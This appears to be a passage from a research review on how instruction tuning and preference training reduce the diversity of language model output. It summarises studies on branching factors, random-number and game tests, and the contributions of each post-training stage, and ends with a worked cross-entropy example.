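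FLAN-T5 offers a test of instruction tuning with mostly short answers. Google made it by training T5, an older kind of model that learned to fill gaps in text, on the larger Flan collection. Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, correlated each model's word-by-word predictions with the reading times of 179 people on the Natural Stories Corpus. The last column shows FLAN-T5 models after further training on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 more general instructions:

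| Parameters | T5 | FLAN-T5 | FLAN-T5 plus Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 0.229 | 0.054 | not tested |
| 250 million | 0.333 | 0.152 | 0.290 |
| 800 million | 0.303 | 0.145 | 0.291 |
| 3 billion | 0.225 | 0.113 | 0.181 |
| 11 billion | 0.260 | 0.274 | 0.267 |

FLAN-style training at least halved the correlation in four of the five model sizes and raised it slightly in the largest. Further training on Alpaca reversed much of the drop in the three middle sizes, so instruction tuning does not inherently lower the correlation. In the Llama pairs that Aw and colleagues tested, instruction tuning barely changed it. The 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.204 before training on Alpaca and 0.206 after. The title of their study refers to a separate result, that the internal activity of tuned models resembled brain scans more closely.

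The correlation between surprisal and reading time, however, reflects only the pattern of surprisal across words, so it would not change if post-training raised every word's surprisal by the same proportion. Aw and colleagues measured next-word loss on WikiText-2 rather than on the stories, so their results don't show whether FLAN-T5 gave the stories' words less probability overall. The drop in correlation shows that FLAN-style training changed the pattern of surprisal in the smaller models. It could have done so by making rare words too likely or too unlikely.

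### Stylistic features and rare names

Two studies from 2026 report similar results for base and chat models where the claim predicts a difference. Both examined text the models wrote themselves rather than human writing, so they are less direct evidence on this question.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) measures 24 features of style in the output of 17 models, including headers, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, Mahapatra divided its frequency in the model's writing by its frequency in a collection of human writing. He compared four base models with their tuned versions and found no significant difference in any pair (every p-value was above 0.25). He concludes that post-training does not cause the gap between the models' frequencies and human ones.

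The test is too noisy to establish that the base and chat models are alike. The mean ratio rose from 8.1 to 104.6 for OLMo 1B, from 4.0 to 10.9 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 2.9 to 7.0 for Mistral 7B. It fell only for Llama 3.1 8B, from 12.4 to 10.6. With so few features, and such large differences between them, even a big change can fail to reach significance. In tuned OLMo, for example, headers appeared about 2,100 times as often as in human text and accounted for more than four fifths of the model's average.

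Mahapatra's results give a better reason for doubt. Every model he tested, including the base models, used semicolons far less often than humans do. The highest rate, from the base version of OLMo 1B, was 11.5% of the human rate. Post-training can't have caused the shortage in the base models. The cause may be the topics he gave the models or the sampling temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens in both base and chat models.

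The other result concerns rare names. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of base and chat models 22,267 factual questions, many of them about little-known people and things. They picked out the wrong answers whose tokens the model had given an average probability of at least 0.95, then checked where the model had ranked the first token of the correct name. That token ranked first in 4.1% of these cases for the base version of Mistral 7B and 3.8% for the chat version, which is possible because a wrong answer can begin with the same token as the right one. In more than 35% of cases it ranked below fiftieth.

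The two rates are nearly equal, but the selection almost guarantees that, because any model that puts 0.95 or more on a wrong name has little probability left for the right one. The base model's rate also rests on very few cases. The model made only 97 such errors, so 4.1% is about four answers, compared with 19 of the 500 that Huang and colleagues sampled from the chat model.

Mistral 7B's chat model was confidently wrong 1,366 times, compared with 97 times for its base model, or about 14 times as often. Both models ranked the correct name about equally low when they were confidently wrong, so they differed mainly in how often they made these errors. Across the five pairs, the chat models made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as their base models. The errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages.

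## How much narrower is the text that chat models write?

When a chat model writes its own answer, it usually has far fewer effective choices at each token than its base model. Long phrases also recur from one answer to the next. But on many tasks, chat models vary their wording more than base models do while saying much the same thing each time.

### Effective choices per token

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token, of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five tasks: answering exam questions, writing news articles, writing stories, writing texts that had to avoid certain words, and continuing strings of random tokens. The base models' branching factors were usually two to five times as large as the chat models'.

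The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the factor could be about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its chat version. A model has a factor of 1.2 if, for example, it gives one token a probability of 0.955 and a single alternative the remaining 0.045. A factor of 12 at each of the first five tokens is equivalent to about 249,000 equally likely openings, compared with two or three for a factor of 1.2.

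Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation (Llama 2 or Llama 3) or the amount of information in the prompt did. The effect was mildest in OLMo 2 and reached tenfold on the random strings. Part of that tenfold gap may come from a difference in task, since a chat model may reply to a random string with a standard remark that the message makes no sense.

A lower temperature hides most of the gap. On science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the factor was 1.31 for the 70B version of Llama 3 and 1.28 for its chat version. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and stopped excluding the least likely tokens, the base model's accuracy on such questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the chat model's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The base model evidently gave more probability to less likely tokens, many of which led to wrong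 answers.

The branching factors are weak evidence about the rarest words, because the team calculated them after nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 had removed the least likely tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.90 and spreads the other 0.10 evenly over a hundred tokens, its branching factor is 2.2 on the full distribution but exactly 1 once those hundred tokens are removed.

### Narrowing within an answer

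Base and chat models both tend to become more predictable as an answer goes on. Yang and colleagues tested whether post-training causes this.

A model normally continues its own earlier tokens. The team instead replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an answer with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue from there. They compared the branching factor at each position with the factor at the same position in an ordinary answer. The model was the same in both cases, so any difference had to come from the text it was continuing.

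In three pairs of base and chat models, the branching factor jumped where the random tokens ended, then generally fell again. This happened in the base models too, so post-training can't be the main cause of the decline. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the way a model builds on its own growing output. Post-training separately lowered the branching factor overall and made it return to its usual level faster. The curve for the chat version of Qwen3-4B was less clear, but its branching factor ranged only from about 1.1 to 1.4, so sampling noise could easily distort it.

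The team also tested more realistic surprises. Each prompt described a task, a plan and a message about what had just happened. In one scenario, a warehouse robot was carrying a fragile package, and the message reported either that it had reached the next corridor or that a cart was blocking the way. The branching factor of the model's reply was higher after bad news or a message of random characters than after news that fitted the plan. The rise was smallest, and sometimes close to zero, in the most heavily post-trained models.

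Unexpected text can therefore make a chat model spread its probability over more words again, at least for a while. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that chat models are slightly more uncertain than base models when the context is human writing.

### Phrases shared between answers

The branching factor doesn't measure how similar whole answers are. Suppose a model splits its probability equally between two near-synonyms and continues in almost the same way after either one. The branching factor at that token is two, but the answers will be nearly identical.

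Li and colleagues found that when chat models continued their own text, the most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7, both on human text and on their own. If the most likely token always had a probability of 0.9, the chance of a model picking it ten times in a row would be 35%. At 0.7, the chance would be only 3%.

Chat models repeated long phrases across their answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues searched the models' 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, such as how Python differs from JavaScript. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in about 60% of a chat model's answers to a prompt, almost twice the share for the base model. About a quarter of the chat model's answers shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

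The researchers chose sampling settings that gave the models similar short-range variety, with p = 0.7 for the base models and p = 0.9 for the chat models. At those settings, 31% of three-token sequences were distinct for the 7B base model and 33% for its chat version. The chat model repeated more long phrases even though its short sequences were slightly more varied.

To find where the repeated phrases occurred, the team lined up the answers with MAFFT, a program biologists use to align DNA and protein sequences. They then looked for "anchor spans", which are passages of at least 30 characters that appeared at the same place in at least a fifth of the answers. Chat answers often contained several of these spans in the same order, with more varied wording between them. The overlap was greatest near the beginning and end of the answers.

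Some of the base models' variety may come from continuing the question instead of answering it.

### Random numbers

For some requests, variety is the correct behaviour. West and Potts (2025) tested such requests in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. They compared each base model with four chat models built on it: Meta's own and three versions of Tülu 3, taken after instruction tuning, DPO and the full recipe.

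West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to choosing every number equally often. The chat models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's chose it most of the time. West and Potts measured the distance from equal frequencies with the chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. This statistic was roughly ten or more times as large for the chat models as for the base models.

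People also tend to pick 7 when asked for a random number. It was already the base models' most common answer, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing bias.

The researchers then raised the temperature of the 8B chat models until the entropy of their next-token distributions was at least as high as the base model's. Even then, the chat models' numbers were further from uniform than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers. If the chat models' distributions were only sharper versions of the base model's, a higher temperature would have undone the difference. The chat models must therefore have changed in other ways too, although differences in prompt format could also contribute.

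The chat models looked better when West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one answer. At 70B, all three Tülu models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, with chi-squared values of 18 to 23 compared with 29. But they did this partly by giving a number too little probability once it had already appeared. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while every chat model's most often had none.

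### Games that punish predictability

In rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, a predictable player loses to an opponent who knows their habits. West and Potts had the models play both games against a program that could read their next-token probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played the move that would beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched whichever of seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose.

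The table gives wins minus losses per 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the percentage of hide-and-seek rounds in which the program failed to find the model:

| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 66.9% | 75.5% |
| Meta's chat model | −36.9 | −50.1 | 43.5% | 31.0% |
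| Tülu 3, instruction tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | 40.9% | 53.1% |
| Tülu 3, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | 22.4% | 33.2% |

The base models did better than every chat model in both games, though their choices were still far from random. The program found the 70B base model in 24.5% of rounds and Meta's 70B chat model in 69.0%, and it would find a perfectly random player in 14.3%. Since the program always searched the most likely place, each model's percentage is roughly the average probability it gave to that place.

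In rock-paper-scissors, the chat models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. West and Potts describe this pattern as a common human habit, and the base models didn't consistently show it.

Random numbers and simple games are far from ordinary writing, and the only ordinary writing West and Potts tested was short poems. Studies of explanations, summaries and stories have found more mixed results.

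### More varied wording, more similar answers

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model wrote five explanations of its answer to each question. The researchers calculated the share of distinct word pairs and one minus Self-BLEU, which is higher when the five explanations differ more in wording.

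The chat models' explanations were more alike than the base models' in all nine comparisons, as measured by one minus Self-BLEU, which is lower when texts share more wording. It fell by between 0.04 and 0.19. But the share of distinct word pairs fell in only six comparisons and rose in the other three. For Llama on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, that share rose from 0.709 to 0.731 while one minus Self-BLEU fell from 0.814 to 0.773.

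The two measures can disagree because a text can avoid repeating itself and still closely resemble other texts. A base model may repeat a phrase several times in one explanation, which lowers the share of distinct pairs, but use different phrases in the next.

Differences in length or in the chosen answer could also affect both measures. To control for this, Proskurina and colleagues repeated the CommonsenseQA comparison using only questions on which both models chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to matching lengths. The chat models' explanations were still more alike for all three model pairs, but the difference was smaller. For Llama, one minus Self-BLEU fell by 0.012, compared with 0.041 in the original comparison. The share of distinct word pairs rose by about 0.05 for Mistral and Llama and barely changed for Qwen.

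The chat models also put more of their probability on a single answer option, even when this didn't make them more accurate. On the broad MMLU exam, Qwen's entropy over the options fell from 0.430 to 0.131 after post-training, where 0 means complete certainty and 1 means an even split. Its accuracy barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.7%.

The split between wording and meaning is clearer in the work of Karouzos and colleagues, whose results on story prompts were an early sign of it. They tested Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The table shows six of them for the base model and for the chat version that answers directly, without reasoning first. "Wording" is the length-adjusted measure of distinct n-grams, and "meaning" is the average distance between embeddings:

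| Task | Wording, base | Wording, chat | Meaning, base | Meaning, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Contested topics | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Very short news summaries | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| School mathematics | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Short Python programs | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

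Variety in meaning fell on all 15 tasks. Variety in wording rose on ten and fell on five: the short news summaries, two mathematics tasks and two programming tasks. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering showed the same rises and falls.

Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how many distinct meanings each set of 16 answers contained. On average, the number fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final chat models. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

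The rise in varied wording may be partly due to the base model repeating itself. Every model could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and at the low temperature of 0.6 a base model can get stuck repeating a passage, which would greatly lower its share of distinct n-grams.

### Common and rare grammar

Post-training could also make models rely more on common sentence structures. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) offers some evidence from eight pairs of Llama and Gemma models. The models had replaced one speaker in 707 short English conversations, with replies of at most 40 tokens. Eberstadt broke each reply into grammar rules, such as a sentence consisting of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and checked which rules it repeated from the other speaker's last turn.

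The base models reused 14% to 17% of those rules and the chat models 19% to 26%, and in every pair the chat model reused more than its base model. The difference was larger for common rules. Eberstadt estimates that the odds of reusing a rule of average frequency were about 1.6 times as high for a chat model as for its base model. For a rule ten times as common, the chat model's odds were about 2.2 times as high, and for a rule ten times as rare, they were still slightly higher, at about 1.1 times.

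Much of this came from the size of the replies. The chat models' replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match any rule. They also overlapped more with unrelated turns from other conversations. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the chat models' odds of reusing a rule were about 0.6 times the base models'. That figure combines common and rare rules, so it can't show whether post-training reduced the use of rare grammar in replies of the same size.

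Eberstadt also measured how close each reply was to the previous turn in wording and in meaning. The chat model's reply was closer in meaning in all eight pairs, but closer in wording in only four.

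## Is human feedback to blame, or does instruction tuning alone do it?

Instruction tuning alone narrows what a model writes, and preference training usually narrows it further. Many people first blamed RLHF, partly because they misunderstood how OpenAI had trained one well-known model. Researchers have since tested open models after each stage of post-training, and they mostly agree that instruction tuning narrows the output but disagree about whether preference training has a larger effect.

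### A mistaken diagnosis

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) traces the first account of mode collapse in RLHF models to an online writer, Janus. In 2022, Janus compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put much more probability on its top choice, 97.

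The change went beyond sharpening, because text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's. Raising the temperature didn't restore variety either. On another question, the model's answers barely changed at 1.4 and soon broke down into nonsense at 1.9. The effect also depended on the prompt. When Janus laid out the request as a Python session, text-davinci-002 chose numbers more evenly than davinci did.

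One of the examples was weaker than it looked. Janus reported that text-davinci-002 kept answering "Are bugs real?" by writing that there is no one answer. Another user found that when the prompt was just the question, the model began that way only about 36% of the time, and in about half of cases it answered that bugs are real.

According to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Before OpenAI published this, Janus had attributed the model's narrowing to RLHF, a natural assumption because OpenAI had called it an InstructGPT model and the InstructGPT paper described RLHF. Janus later corrected the post and accepted that training other than RLHF could also cause mode collapse.

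The correction doesn't completely clear human feedback. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitation, but people's ratings decided which model answers it imitated.

Other researchers then ran similar tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It didn't show the strong preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, they found no consistent difference in entropy between the base model, the supervised model and the RLHF model. They knew of no strong reason to think that RLHF causes more mode collapse than supervised training.

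Their test had its own problems. They first used davinci as the base model, but OpenAI had built both tuned models on code-davinci-002. They added that model after readers pointed out the mistake. Even then, they had only four prompts, and OpenAI revealed the probabilities of only a few top tokens. One reader had found the opposite pattern in poetry, where text-davinci-002 varied its topics and verse forms easily and text-davinci-003 kept producing the same greeting-card style.

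Measuring entropy one token at a time can miss that kind of narrowing. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled a model his team had accidentally over-trained to write text with positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party no matter how they began. The anecdote suggests that training against a reward can narrow a model severely, but not that narrowing requires a reward.

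### Narrowing without RLHF

Open models allow a better test because researchers can download both the base model and the chat version. Jang and colleagues compared three such pairs with different training recipes. Meta used RLHF for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the recipe for Qwen2.5 7B included DPO. Public descriptions of Mistral 7B's chat version mention supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF.

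The team described five distributions to each model: equal odds on the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70:30 choice, and two uneven choices among five options. For each distribution they asked for a single outcome 200 times. They then calculated the total variation distance between the model's answers and the odds they had requested. The averages over the five tasks were:

| | Base model | Chat model |
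|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's distance rose more than Llama's, so a model can move far from the requested odds without any RLHF. Qwen's chat model had almost no variety left. On each of the five tasks, it matched the distance of a model that gives one of the most likely outcomes every time, which would average 0.54.

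Post-training made an existing weakness worse. On the two uneven five-way choices, the base models already had distances of 0.30 to 0.37. One exception was Llama on the 70:30 choice, where its chat model had a distance of only 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

More training of any kind might have had the same effect, so Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model. Its developers continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of non-instruction tokens. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. This suggests that the content of post-training caused the damage, rather than the amount of extra training.

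### Scaling the change in weights

In the comparison above, the base models saw three worked examples before each request, while the chat models saw only the request in their usual template. The prompts could therefore explain part of the gap. Jang and colleagues removed this difference by changing the weights directly. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the update that training had made, τ. Then they added a multiple of it, α, to the base model's weights:

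θ = θ_base + ατ

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 exaggerates the effect of the training. Every version received the same prompt, with three worked examples. For OLMo 2 7B the update came from instruction tuning alone, and for Qwen2.5 7B it came from the whole of post-training. In the table, "distance" is the average over the five tasks, and "top answer" is the average probability of the model's likeliest answer:

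| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, distance | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo 2, top answer | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5, distance | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, top answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

The OLMo 2 rows are the most direct evidence that instruction tuning alone narrows a model. Only the weights differ between the columns, and the update includes no preference training. The first quarter of the update barely changed the distance, but each later quarter increased it. A model with half of the update isn't the same as a model halfway through training, so the table doesn't show when the narrowing happened.

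Without the chat template, Qwen's distance at α = 1 was 0.459, compared with 0.540 with its normal chat prompt. Most of the rise therefore came from the weights. For OLMo 2, the two prompts gave nearly identical distances, 0.317 and 0.321.

### Measurements after each stage

OLMo 2's developers released a version of the model from each stage of post-training. With their normal prompts, the 7B versions had average distances of 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Instruction tuning and DPO added almost equal amounts, 0.085 and 0.090, and RLVR added 0.031.

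*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) finds the same order on more ordinary requests. It measures how surprising each new answer to a prompt is, given the earlier ones. By this measure, OLMo 2 7B's answers became significantly less varied at each of the three stages, on two sets of prompts.

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token, while OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7B model, instruction tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning. Which stage matters more can therefore differ even between two models from the same developers.

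In all of these comparisons, DPO starts from a model that instruction tuning has already changed. The results therefore show how much more variety disappears at each stage, but not what DPO would have done to the base model. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own comparison.

A set of models from RLHFlow, an open project for preference training, allows a slightly better comparison because two versions start from the same instruction-tuned model. One was trained with DPO and the other with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the classic form of RLHF. Instruction tuning reduced the branching factor on stories from 4.05 to 2.35. Yang and colleagues report a further fall to 2.17 for both versions, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which repeats these results, gives 2.19 for PPO. Instruction tuning thus accounts for about nine tenths of the total fall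 with either method.

A third version, trained with iterative DPO, kept more of its variety. Iterative DPO repeatedly collects preferences on the updated model's own answers instead of using one fixed set of pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the new answers expose the model to possibilities a fixed set would leave out. They treat these results as a case study because the effect may depend on the data and settings.

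Instruction tuning also accounts for most of the change in a much simpler test by Parikh. He asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Across all the models, "oak" made up 95% of the trees named. He scored each model by the average surprisal of its answers under the pooled answers of all the other models, so a low score means the model gives the usual answers.

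For one 32B model in the Olmo 3 series, the score fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after instruction tuning, then to 2.18 and 2.15 after the later stages. The first drop of 3.44 bits means the model's typical answer became about eleven times as likely under the other models' answers. The largest drop also came at instruction tuning in the two other series that Parikh tested. Part of the drop at this stage may come from the prompts, because a base model needs a different prompt to answer at all. The score also measures agreement with other models rather than variety, so a model that always named the same rare tree would score high.

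Studies of reasoning show a related loss. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that during supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, a single answer became more likely to be correct, but the chance that at least one of several answers was correct fell, because the model increasingly settled on one line of reasoning and one final answer. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse the fall.

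### How much depends on the training data

The name of a training method doesn't determine how much variety it removes. Karouzos and colleagues followed two lines of Olmo 3 7B models that went through the same three kinds of training on different data. The Think models learn to reason before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The table gives variety in meaning, measured by the average distance between embeddings over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's:

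| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| After instruction tuning | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Instruction tuning appears to have removed 62% of the base model's variety in the Think line, leaving 38%. The developers built the Instruct line from this tuned Think model rather than from the base model, and tuned it again on different examples. This second round raised variety to 62% of the base model's level. The Instruct line's net loss of 38% therefore combines a large fall in the first round with a partial recovery in the second.

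The Think models learned from about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, which two other models had produced. The roughly 2.2 million Instruct examples left out the reasoning and came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider range of sources explains the recovery, but they note that retraining a narrowed model might also have had an effect of its own. The two datasets also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the wider range of sources.

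Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned models on text that other models had written and found that using diverse sources helped to preserve the breadth of the tuned models' output. This supports the explanation that Karouzos and colleagues favour.

DPO's effect depended partly on how much variety instruction tuning had left. DPO reduced the Instruct model's variety by 23 percentage points, more than a third of what remained, but the Think model's by only 4 points, about a tenth. On three mathematics and programming tasks, the Think model's variety rose slightly. Instruction tuning appears responsible for nearly all the loss in the Think line, while DPO appears much more important in the Instruct line.

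Reinforcement learning with automatic checks also had varied effects, raising the Think model's average by 4 points and lowering the Instruct model's by 5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. It made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks in both lines, even where variety in meaning increased.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested six models that received this kind of reinforcement learning straight from the base model, without instruction tuning or DPO. On average, they kept 93% of the base model's variety. Training with a reward for following instructions about form preserved 99%, while training with rewards for working code preserved 88%.

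The 93% is less impressive given the models' quality. A judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, but chose those of the final Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97% of the time. On GSM8K, the six models answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The six models kept their variety partly because the training had changed them so little. Their rewards also came from automatic checks, so the result can't show what human feedback would do to a base model.

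### Small doses of instruction tuning

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, first collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models. After instruction tuning alone, the answers to most requests had an average embedding similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. DPO and RLVR increased the similarity only modestly. The team left out base models because those models would have needed different prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the similarity instruction tuning caused.

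To examine that, the team tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They asked the tuned model for 100 metaphors about each topic. For every topic except hope, one image was clearly the most common, such as a river for time, although no training example had taught the model that choice.

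Next, they added a single metaphor about each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common in the model's answers, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. In another version, they added strange comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich. A single example was never enough for the model to learn these comparisons, and a river still appeared in 48% of its metaphors about time.

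Instruction tuning can create a new preference, but this takes more examples than strengthening one from pretraining. Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning only amplifies preferences from pretraining, but in their own experiments the model learned the food metaphor about time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training examples.

One example of a common choice made that choice much more common, while one example of an unusual choice had little or no effect. For uncommon words, this asymmetry matters more than the average loss. If ordinary instruction data work the same way, an occasional unusual answer would do little to preserve the probability of uncommon words. However, the experiment covered only five topics and one small model, and it tested images in metaphors rather than words in general.

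### Why the studies disagree

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, put most of the blame on DPO. They and Yang's team both tested OLMo 2 7B on stories, so differences in model size or training data can't explain their opposite conclusions.

Peeperkorn and colleagues had each model write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Several measures of variety fell after both instruction tuning and DPO, while RLVR had little further effect. DPO stood out on recall and MAUVE, which both compare the model's stories with human ones. Recall is roughly the share of human stories that lie close to one of the model's stories in embedding space. MAUVE compares the overall distributions of the two sets of stories, so a lower MAUVE score can reflect a loss of variety or a loss of quality.

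The branching factor and recall can blame different stages even when both are accurate. Imagine a base model that can write 16 plots in 100 wordings each, with all 1,600 stories equally likely. Instruction tuning keeps every plot but leaves only 10 wordings for each. DPO then keeps the 10 wordings but leaves only four plots:

| | Plots | Wordings per plot | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16 | 100 | 10.6 |
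| After instruction tuning | 16 | 10 | 7.3 |
| After DPO | 4 | 10 | 5.3 |

Entropy falls by 3.3 bits during instruction tuning and 2 bits during DPO, so a study of token choices would identify instruction tuning as the main cause, while a study that counted plots would find no drop until DPO. Nobody has shown that OLMo 2 changed in exactly this way, but the example shows why the two results don't contradict each other.

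*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction. It measures both the variety in models' token predictions and the variety in their generated answers during a controlled version of post-training. Instruction tuning and reward-based training affected the two kinds of variety differently, so which stage reduces diversity most depends on which kind is measured.

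Peeperkorn and colleagues' prompts could also have hidden part of the effect of instruction tuning. They supplied the first 20 tokens of a human story each time so that base models would write stories too. The gap between base and chat models is usually widest at the start of an answer, so these openings replaced the tokens where instruction tuning may have had the largest effect. Using 50 different openings also added some variety.

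Which training stage does more harm depends on the task, even when the models and the experimenters are the same. In West and Potts's games, instruction tuning hurt the 8B Tülu model more than DPO did at hide-and-seek, while DPO hurt it more at rock-paper-scissors.

None of these studies reports how the surprisal of unusual human words changes from one training stage to the next. Yang and colleagues left out the least likely tokens, as did Peeperkorn and colleagues. Jang and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, but the rarest outcome they requested was meant to occur one time in ten. Their results show that instruction tuning can lower the probability of less likely answers, but its effect on the least likely ones remains largely unmeasured.

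### Preferences at second hand

Instruction tuning and human feedback have also become harder to separate, because developers of open models often take their instruction examples from existing chat models. The Instruct version of Olmo 3, for example, learned partly from the answers of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained using RLHF. A model that imitates such answers may pick up narrow habits that preference training created, even without preference training of its own.

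Even the experiment by Fortier and colleagues had some of this influence, because they used Claude, Anthropic's chat model, to write the metaphors and a reward model from Tülu 3 to choose the best version of each tuned model. Conversely, some of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 came from a GPT model's judgements, so the feedback in that stage was not entirely human.

FLAN largely avoids the problem because its reference answers are older than the popular chat models. But the FLAN-T5 results only show which words a model gave low probability, not whether its answers became less varied.

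A cleaner test would tune one copy of a base model only on human-written answers that weren't selected using ratings, and put another copy straight through preference training. Comparing both with the original would show what each method does alone. None of the stage comparisons above includes both copies. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that instruction tuning can narrow a model without a preference stage of its own, but not that it would narrow the model as much if there were no preference-trained models to imitate.

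## Why would imitating example answers lower the probability of rare words?

Instruction tuning can lower the probability of rare words because the example answers use them less often than the base model predicts, or because the training set has too few answers to each prompt to include them. Experiments on topics, writing styles and survey answers support both explanations. The loss itself does not target rare words, and the claim that FLAN-style data in particular lowers their probability is still a conjecture.

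### One step of training

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, called cross-entropy. Training adjusts each token's logit, u(i), against the slope of this loss. With step size η, the changes are:

reference token: +η(1 − p(i))

every other token: −η p(i)

The reference token's logit rises by one minus its probability, and every other logit falls by that token's own probability. Suppose the reference answer continues "The sea was" with "blue", and η is 1:

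| | Base model | Change in logit | After one step | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| calm | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| grey | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| pewter | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

In the first step, "pewter" loses 22% of its probability and "calm" loses 39%. Likely alternatives lose a larger share of their probability than unlikely ones, so the step doesn't specifically penalize rare words. After ten steps, "pewter" has 23% of its original probability and "calm" has 11%.

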